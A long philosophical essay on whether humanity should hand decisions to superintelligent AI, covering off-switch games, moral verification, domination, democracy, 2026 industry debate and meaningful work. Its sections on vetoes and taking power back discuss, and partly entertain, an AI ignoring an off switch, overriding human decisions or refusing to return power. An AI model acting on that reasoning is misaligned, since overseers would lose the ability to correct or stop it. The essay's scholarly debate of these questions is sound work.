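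Even a loyal machine with a perfectly rational owner may have a reason not to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that has code for deleting files. The AI knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the human knows which version she has. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, and new code crashes the old one. With the paper's chosen payoffs, always asking her yields an average payoff of 1, while running old code without asking and asking only about new code yields 1.75.

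They also prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone without loss. A superintelligence that knew everything people know, including what they want, would therefore gain nothing by asking them. If the AI could tell a perfectly rational human everything it had observed, she could safely decide alone. Real people could not absorb everything a superintelligence observes, let alone reason about it perfectly.

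Uncertainty may not make a machine defer to people even when they know more than it does. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons. An AI might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain of learning our actual preferences.

This supports part of what Bentham's Bulldog says about human vetoes. He compares giving people a veto over a superintelligence to letting a rank amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The amateur would occasionally stop a blunder but far more often stop a good move. He adds that a superintelligence would be most useful on the moral questions where people are most stubborn, since people tend to correct the errors they don't mind correcting. However, everyone can see that Carlsen is better at chess because he wins, and people have no similar way to identify the better moral philosopher.

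### Checking a better philosopher

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AIs failed to find them, he thinks they would probably come closer than humans. Evolution never selected humans for philosophical knowledge, but he thinks they acquired some as a by-product of general reasoning. AIs might do the same, and their makers can also aim for that knowledge directly.

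He places today's models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below PhD students, so professional philosophers can judge them. To check models that are better than any human, he proposes grading in stages. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so philosophers would grade AIs until some were a little better than they were. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

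His interviewer, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough, and the two discussed whether people could even tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. Small errors could add up. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on a sound standard and no later generation could repair a faulty one, the standard would have about a 60% chance of still being sound after ten generations and about a 36% chance after twenty. A graders' mistake could also persist because AIs that shared it would get better marks and go on to grade others.

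They also discussed the danger that graders might reject moral reasoning because its conclusions seem weird, which could lock in something mediocre. This is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who expects the correct moral view to look bizarre to us. If graders failed every bizarre conclusion, they would throw out the discoveries he hopes for, but if they passed them all, they would lose one of their few ways of noticing that an argument had gone wrong. He also accepts that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case graders could not choose between them by the quality of their reasoning.

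He thinks a plan from Carl Shulman may be more promising. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason differently, some relying more on intuition, for example, and others on simple theories. They would test them all on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust the most accurate ones on ethics.

This is a sensible way to find good reasoners, but the test could miss differences in what they care about. The two versions of the factory machine made the same forecasts, so they would get the same score on a forecasting test, although only one cared about injured workers. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. He hopes that superintelligences would at least lack common human biases, such as our failure to grasp the scale of large problems. But removing those biases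 would not determine what a mind cares about to begin with.

He would put more trust in answers that different methods agreed on. Agreement is good evidence if the methods are independent, but models trained on the same text may share its mistakes. A better test might be to train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it came to condemn slavery. If it did, it would have gone beyond most of its sources in a direction we now think correct. But this would test the model only on moral questions we believe we have already answered.

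One could reply that an AI can explain its reasons, since people often follow proofs they could never have found, and moral arguments may be similar. But if people find the AI's argument convincing, they can act on it themselves, which weakens the case for taking the decision away from them. If they don't, they have to rely on the AI's reputation in other subjects. Adelstein's best answer is that people may accept an argument but not act on it, or may need weeks to follow it when they have only minutes. Those are reasons to let an AI carry out conclusions that people have accepted, or would accept if they had time, but not conclusions they have examined and rejected.

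Another reader asked an AI to criticise the essay and posted the result, which calls the verification problem fatal because people can't test an AI's moral judgement without already knowing the right answers. This goes too far, since people can test whether an AI lies, contradicts itself, gets facts wrong or is cruel in cases where nobody disputes what cruelty is. An AI that passed might deserve a lot of power over decisions whose aims people share, such as preventing famines. But these tests provide the least evidence about disputed questions, such as how many people there should be, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of the future's value depends on getting those questions right.

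### Taking power back

Being able to undo a handover would help if people can't be sure in advance that it is wise. Bentham's Bulldog says humans should ideally be able to reverse an early handover through some legal process, like a constitutional convention. He also wants AIs trained to worry about making anything permanent.

He denies that handing power to AIs is a uniquely irreversible risk. Leaving power with people could also close off better options, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He sees no obvious reason why it is safer for humans to hold power that might later pass to AIs than for AIs to hold power that might later return to humans.

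One reason is that people who still hold power can hand it over whenever they choose, if suitable machines exist, but getting it back would depend on the machines. Those machines would be far more intelligent than we are and would run much of what we rely on. According to the AI-written critique, no legal mechanism could then force them to give up power. People might also have lost the skills they would need to govern again.

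So a handover would be reversible only if the AIs were willing to reverse it, and the off-switch game suggests that they might not be. The right to take back power works like an off switch for a government. A machine that cares only about good outcomes, and is rightly confident that it governs better than people would, has a reason to ignore the switch. The argument that persuaded people to hand over power, that the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them, would also support the machine's refusal to give it back. To honour a mistaken human request to return power, the machine would need some other motive, such as valuing promises or people's right to decide.

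Engineers might be able to build in such a motive, but it would have to last. The third condition requires AIs that keep revising their values, and an AI might reason its way out of a promise to give power back. Exempting that promise from revision would lock in one value, but this may be acceptable because it would protect people against errors in all the AI's other values.

Outsiders could also change the AIs after the handover. One reader worried that the states and companies that control and can rewrite AIs could use them to capture every institution. Adelstein replied that AIs under such influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could make its AIs virtuous to encourage a handover, then seize control. In that case, people would have judged the AIs' virtue before the company interfered. As a safeguard, Adelstein's essay suggests requiring AIs from several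 developers to agree on a plan, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion.

Forethought's interview raised the opposite possibility, that people should tie themselves "to the mast" and make the handover permanent. Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People might likewise want to stop themselves from taking back power in a panic, or because a demagogue told them to. But Odysseus knew what the danger was and when it would end, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed. People who bound themselves permanently to a superintelligence would have to be sure of its values in advance, including on questions where they can't yet check its answers.

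## Does better judgement give a right to decide?

Suppose engineers build a machine with better values and judgement than any human, and everyone has excellent evidence of this. People would then no longer need an off switch to protect themselves against the machine having bad values. But the machine may still have no right to tell them what to do, just as a neighbour who knows better than you how to bring up your children has no right to take over.

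### The navigator and the boss

Plato thought that knowledge entitles people to rule. In the *Republic* he describes a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they call the one man who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato thought democracies treated philosophers the same way. He wanted rulers who had spent years on mathematics and philosophy, had proved themselves in lesser offices, and owned no property that might tempt them. A superintelligence could meet these requirements better than anyone in Plato's Greece. Bentham's Bulldog sets similar conditions for handover, including skill in philosophy and a trial with smaller decisions.

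A navigator normally takes passengers to the port they ask for. Plato would let philosophers choose the port too, because he thinks they know what is good. We are assuming that the machine also knows this, so we can't object that nobody is an expert on which goals are good.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund agrees with Plato that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than the rest which ones these are. He denies only that this knowledge gives them authority. A citizen can admit that an expert may well be right and still ask what makes the expert the boss. For example, if a journalist has better evidence than the jury had that an acquitted man is a murderer, she may publish it, but she may not imprison him.

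Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens disagree about who is wise. If graduates had extra votes, for example, other people could suspect them of sharing biases that no exam would reveal. The objection is weaker against our imaginary machine. If everybody has excellent evidence that it judges better than any human, reasonable people no longer disagree about who is wise. Estlund might then have to allow it to rule, provided they could all accept the arrangement.

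He also argues that people can come under someone's authority without agreeing to it, if refusing would be wrong. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger has a duty to obey her even though he never consented. If only a machine could organise the response to a disaster, it might have this kind of authority. But the flight attendant's authority comes from the emergency and ends with it, however much she knows.

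Better judgement is therefore not enough by itself to give anyone authority, though it may be enough in the right circumstances.

### When a directive binds

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz tries to specify those circumstances. People have reasons to act whether or not anyone gives them orders. A patient, for instance, has a reason to take whichever treatment will cure her. According to Raz, a directive normally binds a person if she would act better on her own reasons by following it than by deciding for herself what to do. Her reasons can include moral ones, such as other people's needs.

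Raz adds that a binding directive replaces the person's own calculation rather than becoming one more factor in it. Suppose a doctor picks the right one of two treatments 95% of the time, her patient does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 32% of cases, and the doctor is right in about 89% of those. A patient who always follows the doctor gets the right treatment 95% of the time. If she follows her own opinion in half of the disagreements, she gets it about 83% of the time.

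On this account, the scope of an authority varies from person to person. Drug safety rules that bind most of us may not bind an expert pharmacologist, who knows as much as the officials who wrote them. No human expert could claim the same exemption from a superintelligence's rules, so its authority might seem to cover nearly everything people do.

But Raz makes an exception, which he discusses at length in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). A directive binds only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Hardly anyone would insist on choosing the thickness of a beam themselves if they were likely to choose worse. A machine might also be able to predict which of two suitors would make a woman happier, and she might be wise to ask it, but most people would still say the choice is hers, even if she is likely to choose worse.

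People who agree that a machine judges better can still disagree about how much this exception covers. Bentham's Bulldog treats the choice of a society's aims rather like the choice of a medical treatment, where the result matters most. Amodei, who puts self-determination above efficiency, treats it more like the choice of a husband. More evidence of the machine's wisdom may not settle this disagreement, but it is relevant, because the exception involves a comparison that depends on how bad the mistakes would be. For example, if the machine knew that one of the suitors had poisoned his last two wives, we would be much less willing to let the woman find out for herself.

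The exception fits private choices better than public ones. Someone who marries badly mostly harms herself. A town that votes to empty its sewage into a river harms people downstream who had no vote, and the townspeople's interest in deciding for themselves does little to justify that harm. Each voter also has very little influence on the result, so it isn't obvious that voting is a way of deciding for oneself. Anyone who thinks the exception covers politics has to explain why a decision that millions of people make together should matter so much to each of them.

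Even outside the exception, Raz's account may give too much weight to good judgement. Stephen Darwall objects that if a financial expert would manage your savings better than you do, you may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no standing to demand that you obey. If he is right, we would be foolish to ignore a superintelligence's advice, but its authority would have to come from something other than its better judgement.

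### The kind owner

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers got control, they might decide to keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be a disaster however kind the owners were.

He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. According to Pettit, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interferer to respect the interests of those affected, as they see them. The traditional example is a slave with an easy-going master. The master may never give an order, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him, and he had better keep the master in a good mood. If people are free as long as nobody actually stops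 them, as the rival view holds, it is hard to explain what is wrong with the slave's position.

A friendly superintelligence might interfere with people only when doing so was good for them. Sparrow answers that it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge its use and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one, so even if it listened to every complaint and explained itself well, people would depend on its willingness to go on listening.

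Sparrow argues that people would still not be free even if the machine were certain never to want to harm them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the machine were designed so that it could not want to act against them. Sparrow is unsure that such a machine would count as an agent, and doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

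He adds Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is rich and the other poor. People living alongside a superintelligence would have reason to please it, as dogs please their owners.

The armies of most democracies could probably overthrow their governments, but the citizens of Denmark are not slaves of the Danish army, so a mere ability to interfere might seem too low a bar for domination. This example doesn't refute Sparrow, because a superintelligence that needed nobody's cooperation would be much harder to check than an army. Generals need thousands of soldiers to obey them, and most soldiers would refuse to overthrow the government. Dean Ball points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automation could end this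 dependence.

If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, a superintelligence that nobody could stop would dominate people even if it obeyed every parliament, so refusing to hand over decisions would not make them free. Sparrow accepts something close to this, and concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. His argument counts specifically against handover only while people can still restrain the machines and would lose that ability by putting them in charge.

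Sparrow also concedes that in some circumstances people might be right to agree to become an AI's pets. So even for him, domination is a weighty reason against doing so, but one that other reasons could outweigh.

### Would it be bad if God existed?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in four steps.

1. People should want freedom.
2. If so, they should want nothing to dominate them.
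3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.
4. They should therefore hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

Luck accepts the second premise, since on Pettit's view being free means that nobody dominates you. Luck tests the third premise by replacing the machine with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good.

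Luck finds that Sparrow's reasons also apply to God. God's goodness does not give people control over what he does, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. God can't want to do evil, but theists don't usually deny that he is an agent, so perhaps a machine that couldn't want to harm people would also be an agent. If Sparrow's argument is sound, people should hope that God does not exist, so anyone who wants God to exist has to reject one of its premises.

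Some people would accept the conclusion. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God, and suspected that many others shared his problem with cosmic authority. Luck's comparison also leaves out the fact that people can't choose whether God exists but will choose whether to build a superintelligence. Someone could therefore welcome the existence of a perfectly good God and still think it reckless to try to make one.

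Luck finally rejects the first premise. He imagines that new technology makes humanity so decadent that it decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one version, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the superintelligence can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although the machine in it dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while leaving room for a guardian that interferes only when it is right to do so.

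He supports this with Anca Gheaus's work on parents. Parents have power over their children that nobody can fully check, and Gheaus argues that removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She wants the least dominating way of bringing up children that still provides these things.

Luck's two futures show that preserving freedom does not justify accepting every harm, which Sparrow had already partly conceded. But the guardian in the story only prevents a massacre and otherwise leaves people to choose their own goals, so one could accept Luck's argument and still oppose handover. Gheaus's standard may even count against handover, because advice from machines might bring many of the same benefits with less domination. Parents' power over their children, unlike a permanent handover, also ends when the children grow up.

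Luck argues only that if the existence of a friendly superintelligence were bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason. He does not claim that its existence would be good, and he isn't confident that it would be the right kind of guardian.

### Who would lose a vote?

Bentham's Bulldog discusses a more familiar complaint, that handover would disenfranchise humans. He points out that people already elect representatives instead of voting on every important question, and calls this a form of handover. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* expresses concern about the same habit, arguing that voting every few years and leaving the rest to officials and experts has prepared people to let AI decide for them.

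Representatives, however, have to stand for re-election. A senator lives under the laws she passes and can lose her seat to someone who thinks her judgement is poor. An AI that stood for election every four years, and left office when it lost, would be a representative too, and electing it would not disenfranchise anybody. Bentham's Bulldog wants people to be able to reverse an early handover, but regular elections would give them something close to the veto over better judgement that he opposes.

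He also expects digital minds to outnumber humans. He cites an estimate from Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human, though he warns readers not to take the number literally. He argues that with so many digital voters, the only way to prevent handover would be to disenfranchise them.

We don't know whether software can have experiences, but suppose it can. One mind, one vote would still be hard to apply if voters could copy themselves. A single mind that doubled its numbers every week would outnumber all living humans after 33 weeks, and elections would go to whoever could afford the most computers. Any sensible rule about copies, such as limiting their number or making them share a vote, would affect who won. People could also choose not to create so many minds, which would disenfranchise no one, since minds that never exist have no votes to lose. A totalist might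 regret that those happy lives were never lived, but that objection is not about voting rights. A digital majority would rule because of its numbers, even if its judgement were worse than that of humans.

His other main answer is that democracy may be valuable only as a means to good decisions. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop, and most voters know little about what they vote on.

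Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. This probably led to bad laws. But even if the men had passed exactly the laws the women wanted, most of us would say that the women still had a complaint, because the men treated them as people whose opinions didn't count. So a vote seems valuable partly as a recognition of equal standing.

Whether machine rule would insult people in this way depends partly on what the machine is. Machine rule need not rank any human above another, so in one respect it is less objectionable than rule by educated humans. If the machine is only a procedure for making decisions, it is hard to see whom people would be inferior to, apart from anyone who controlled it. But Bentham's Bulldog wants to give digital minds political rights because they may be beings whose interests matter. If they are, one class of beings would be ruling another on the ground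 that it is wiser, and humans would have much the same complaint as the Swiss women.

These two answers are also harder to combine than they seem. If votes are valuable only as a means, a digital mind without a vote has no grounds for complaint as long as humans look after its interests. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that he needs only one answer to be right. If votes matter in themselves, digital minds should have them and will win; otherwise, the best judge should decide. That reply works up to a point, but a majority that wins fairly doesn't gain unlimited power over a permanent minority, and humans would then be the minority that needed constitutional protection.

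He offers a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This has some appeal, because few people have plans that involve distant galaxies, and the case for letting people decide is strongest in their own affairs. But AIs with the resources of the rest of the universe could take the solar system whenever they liked, so on Pettit's account they would dominate the humans in it. He also says that if disenfranchising people is wrong, AIs with better moral judgement would know this and leave them free. They might, but people would then govern themselves only with the AIs' permission, like the slave with the easy-going master.

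Finally, he argues that even if human votes matter in themselves, the benefits of handover outweigh them, because it might benefit at least billions of beings for each human who lost a say. If that were the choice, keeping the votes would be hard to defend. But the figure depends on AIs being more likely than humans to count the interests of digital minds, and humans might be able to protect those minds by law without giving up power.

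### The argument of November 2026

Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described the background in a lecture at Harvard that October. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture, gives his own views and not the company's. He thinks many people in the industry expect humans to lose their primacy but rarely say so. He imagines a company whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts and invest its money better than any human could. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a powerful incentive to hand control to the AIs, and so do its competitors' owners.

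In early November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and his colleague Greg Brockman also rejected a gradual handover, which Altman warned could happen by accident as well as on purpose.

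On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In the post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length, he called for technology that gives all humans more agency. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He believed a good outcome was possible, but thought it would probably require the whole industry to change course.

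Three days later, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were resisting "a common view inside Anthropic" (quoted by Nash in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*) that people should let superintelligent AIs make some of humanity's decisions. According to Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humans will hand over authority, and should do so safely instead of fighting to keep it. The sources were describing what some employees believed, not company policy. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control. Ball told Axios that the idea was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good".

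Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Since ancient Greece and Rome, he wrote, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He would use AI in politics to help citizens find common ground, and leave the decisions to them.

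He distinguished governing from doing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating tasks will save lives, but many people may lose their jobs, and AIs that built their own successors might improve faster than people could control. He thinks governments, companies and individual consumers should each make some of the decisions about which tasks to automate, and no single decision-maker should make them all. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

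The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei did not address some of his earlier remarks. In February he said that when lives or safety are at stake, people really want AI to take over. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. The first remark is consistent with his distinction if he had particular tasks in mind. The second is a prediction, which doesn't mean he wants it to happen. Still, someone who expects AIs to give humans orders ought to explain how democratic institutions would stay in charge of those AIs.

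Amodei's comparison with autocracy isn't exact. Much of the case against autocrats is that they are cruel, greedy or badly informed, and none of this applies to a machine with better values and judgement. Estlund's point that being right doesn't make anyone the boss still applies. But the word "efficiency" understates the case for letting machines decide, since Bentham's Bulldog hopes that they would end wrongs that most people are content to live with. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs by decree in 1861. This didn't give him a right to rule, but few people now wish that he had waited for an elected parliament. "Never" therefore seems too strong, and it is more plausible that self-determination is a very weighty reason that a large enough gain could outweigh.

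His distinction between governing and tasks is roughly the distinction between setting goals and working towards them. It is useful, but a society could hand over so many tasks that its people no longer understood what they were supposed to govern. Even then, the owners in Ball's example would still be legally in charge. Amodei recognises the problem for one task, building the next generation of AIs, and wants limits on it.

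Altman and Wang say in these statements that people should stay in control, but they do not explain why people should if machines would make better decisions. The closest Altman comes to a reason is saying that losing "all agency and control and voice" would be "a terrible sales pitch" even for a cure for cancer, but this concerns what people would accept. Ball does give a reason. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued in his lecture that humans are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it.

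The Salient's critic complains that Ball gives no role to virtue or value, and so can't explain what is worth preserving about human primacy. Ball's appeal to history is also weak because if AIs make most of the next century's discoveries, they will have an impressive history of their own and, by the same reasoning, a growing claim to be in charge. Those discoveries would not weaken a human claim based on what people lose when they stop deciding for themselves.

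## Which sources of meaning and purpose depend on people deciding for themselves?

People might lose meaning in their lives if they let machines choose their goals. Whether they would depends on where meaning comes from. Philosophers often test their answers on Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, with the stone rolling back down each time he nears the top.

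In *Good and Evil* (1970), Richard Taylor told two altered versions of the story of Sisyphus. In one, Sisyphus rolls up many different stones, which stay at the top and become a beautiful temple. In the other, the stone still rolls back, but the gods take pity on him and give him an overwhelming desire to roll stones, so he spends eternity doing exactly what he wants.

Taylor thought that a desire to roll stones was enough to give Sisyphus's life meaning. This is a subjective view, on which meaning depends on a person's own attitude to what he does. On an objective view, it depends on whether what he does is worthwhile, so Sisyphus's stones would have to be used for something like a temple, whether or not he cared about it. Both views have awkward results. On the subjective view, a man who happily spent his life counting blades of grass would have a meaningful life. On the objective view,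 so would a surgeon who saved hundreds of people but found every day pointless.

Susan Wolf combines the subjective and objective accounts of meaning. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, quotes her view that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. On this view, Sisyphus would have to both build the temple and want to build it for his life to have meaning.

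In Taylor's second version, the gods chose Sisyphus's purpose for him. None of these three views, at least in its simple form, requires him to choose it himself. On these views, if the temple is worth building and he wants to build it, it doesn't matter who thought of it or how he came to want it. A superintelligence that set people's goals and made them enthusiastic about them would be acting like Taylor's gods.

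Many people would still pity this Sisyphus, which suggests he lacks something. Perhaps it is authorship, which means that a choice and the end it serves are one's own. Some subjective theories come closer to requiring this. Kirsten Egerstrom, whom Scripter discusses, thinks part of a person's life is meaningful when it is fundamental to who they are and they endorse it. But Sisyphus might endorse his stone-rolling too, if the gods left him no other desire to judge it by.

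Since the general theories don't settle the matter, it helps to ask what each particular source of meaning requires. It may require effort, making a difference, or choosing the goal. A girl who helps her father bake a cake makes an effort, even if he would have baked an equally good one without her. A passenger who pulls the emergency brake on a runaway tram makes a great difference with hardly any effort. A retired couple who decide to spend their savings on a garden instead of a cruise choose a goal, even if a gardener does all the digging.

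### Achievement

Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion at Go, lost a match 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019. He said that even if he became the best human player, he would no longer be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, start from his case and argue that automation threatens people's achievements, which they consider a key part of meaningful work. They weigh four things when they judge an achievement:

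1. how valuable the result is;
2. how far the person brought it about, other than by luck;
3. what it cost her in effort, time, attention or stress;
4. how voluntary her commitment was.

The second explains why a lottery winner has not achieved her wealth. The third covers preparation as well as effort on the day. A professional marathon runner may struggle less during a race than a beginner, but she has given up years to training. The fourth matters less than one might expect. Someone forced at gunpoint to run a marathon has still achieved something by finishing it, so a person can achieve something without having chosen the goal.

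An achievement gap opens when machines take over work in which people used to achieve things, which can happen even if everyone keeps a job. Danaher and Nyholm compare people who maintain machines to a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but do not perform it. People who carry out a machine's plans lose the creative part of the work. Supervisors keep more of it, but even they may contribute little to particular results. AlphaGo's designers, for instance, did not think of the moves that beat Lee Sedol.

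The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, is a more recent case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had found it with Claude. The goal was his own. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he told CNN Türk after graduating from Harvard that he dreamed of solving the problem.

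CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Alpöge set the direction, while Claude did much of the technical work and supplied a key idea. He said Claude far outpaced him near the end. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) adds that he had not yet mastered all the mathematical details.

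By Danaher and Nyholm's standards, the result is extremely valuable and his commitment was voluntary. Six weeks is a small sacrifice, although he had trained for years, like the runner. His contribution is the hardest factor to judge. He contributed more than a lottery winner does, since few people could have steered the work, but he was less responsible for the proof than a mathematician who worked out every step would have been. Although he chose the goal, his achievement was smaller than if he had proved the hypothesis alone.

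People can also achieve something without having chosen the end. Suppose an AI that runs a research programme assigns a mathematician a minor theorem she would never have chosen, and she proves it without help after two years. The proof is entirely her achievement, even though she had no say over the end. Control over ends therefore neither guarantees achievement nor is necessary for it.

Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on the same problem as Alpöge and Claude, and had shown other mathematicians his work months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Experts are still checking his 900-page draft, which he wrote without AI. If it is right, it took as much skill and effort as it would have if he had announced it first.

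The philosopher Harvey Lederman would say that Masullo has lost little. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman argues that being first has no value in itself. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life was any worse, because he still saved a vast number of people.

But the aliens kept their penicillin to themselves, so Fleming's discovery still saved lives. If a machine had already supplied every hospital with antibiotics, his discovery would have saved nobody. Making a difference matters, even if being first does not. Masullo's proof might still make a difference, because Alpöge and Claude's full argument is more than 250,000 pages long and people may learn more from his 900 pages. He would have less to contribute if a superintelligence could also write the clearest short proof.

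Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, accepts that automation can remove some achievements but doubts that it must leave people with fewer overall. A program that diagnoses cancer may make a specialist's skill less valuable, but it may also help a rural doctor save patients she would otherwise have lost. Scripter calls this achievement spread. Automation can also free people for other difficult work, which he calls an achievement swap. Economists, for example, used to spend much of their time on laborious calculations and now spend more of it designing statistical models.

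Both require that people still have difficult and valuable things to do. Scripter imagines a device that lets ordinary people cure any disease by touch, and agrees it may take the achievement out of medicine. He says medical AI will not be like this in the near or middle term, because the rest of a doctor's job will remain hard. That is reasonable for a diagnostic program, but it gives little reassurance about a machine that also does the rest of the job better.

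### Being told what to do

Danaher and Nyholm cite Amazon warehouse workers, who collect goods along a route an algorithm chose, as one example of people who carry out a machine's plans. Scripter thinks these workers have lost something other than achievement. Choosing a path between the shelves was never much of an achievement, and fetching goods at speed for a whole shift is still hard, so a worker may be proud of being the fastest.

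He has lost control over his own movements. The scanner that directs him also lets managers track his pace and threaten his job if he slows down. One worker told a researcher that following the scanner required no thought, and that eight hours could feel like 24.

Scripter calls this an autonomy gap. He thinks the distinction affects how employers should respond. Managers who thought their workers lacked a sense of achievement might hold competitions and give out awards, but the algorithm would still control every step the workers took.

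The warehouse worker has lost control over tasks and means, but his employer always set the ends. A handover to AI would create an autonomy gap over the ends themselves. Members of a city council might work hard and skilfully and achieve a great deal, but they would be carrying out goals that an AI had set for the city.

Danaher expresses a broader worry in a 2019 paper, *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*. A moral agent acts and is responsible for what she does. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter and whom others can help or harm. Most adults are both, while a newborn is only a patient. Danaher fears that as people rely more on machines, they will become less able and less willing to act as responsible agents. They would then mainly be recipients of what machines did for them, which could happen even if the machines treated them very well.

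Suppose a woman has to decide whether her father, who has dementia, should move into a care home for his safety or stay in his own house, as he wishes. If a machine decides, he may be better off, and she may be relieved. But taking responsibility for this choice may be part of what being his daughter means to her. She would keep that if she made the decision and a machine found the home and arranged the move.

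People who carry out other people's choices are still responsible for their own actions. A soldier who obeys a criminal order does wrong, because he could have refused. But he is not responsible for the war's aims in the way that the government is. Responsibility for aims requires the power to choose them, and people don't gain that power by working towards somebody else's aims, however absorbing the work is.

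### When machines do everything better

Some sources of meaning would be at risk even if people kept every decision for themselves. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well. They would then enter what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which there is no practical need for human effort.

In a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of nearly all paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a culture that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature, conversation and other leisure. Deep redundancy is the loss of practical reasons to do almost anything, including things people do for their own benefit. For example, tiny machines could keep your muscles in shape while you slept, and brain editing could make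 you fluent in Portuguese without lessons.

Lederman recalls one of Bostrom's most uncomfortable examples, bringing up children. If a robot would never snap at your child and you sometimes would, it might be selfish to insist on doing the job yourself. Lederman is not sure this is right. Much of what people do for each other is small-scale, and the value of doing it themselves may outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

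Bostrom is optimistic about life even under deep redundancy. People could have intense pleasure, experiences of great beauty, and what he calls artificial purpose, which comes from tasks and challenges that an AI designs for them. His book also describes purposes that come from other people's wishes. If your grandmother wants you to sing at her birthday, for example, a robot with a better voice can't do it for you.

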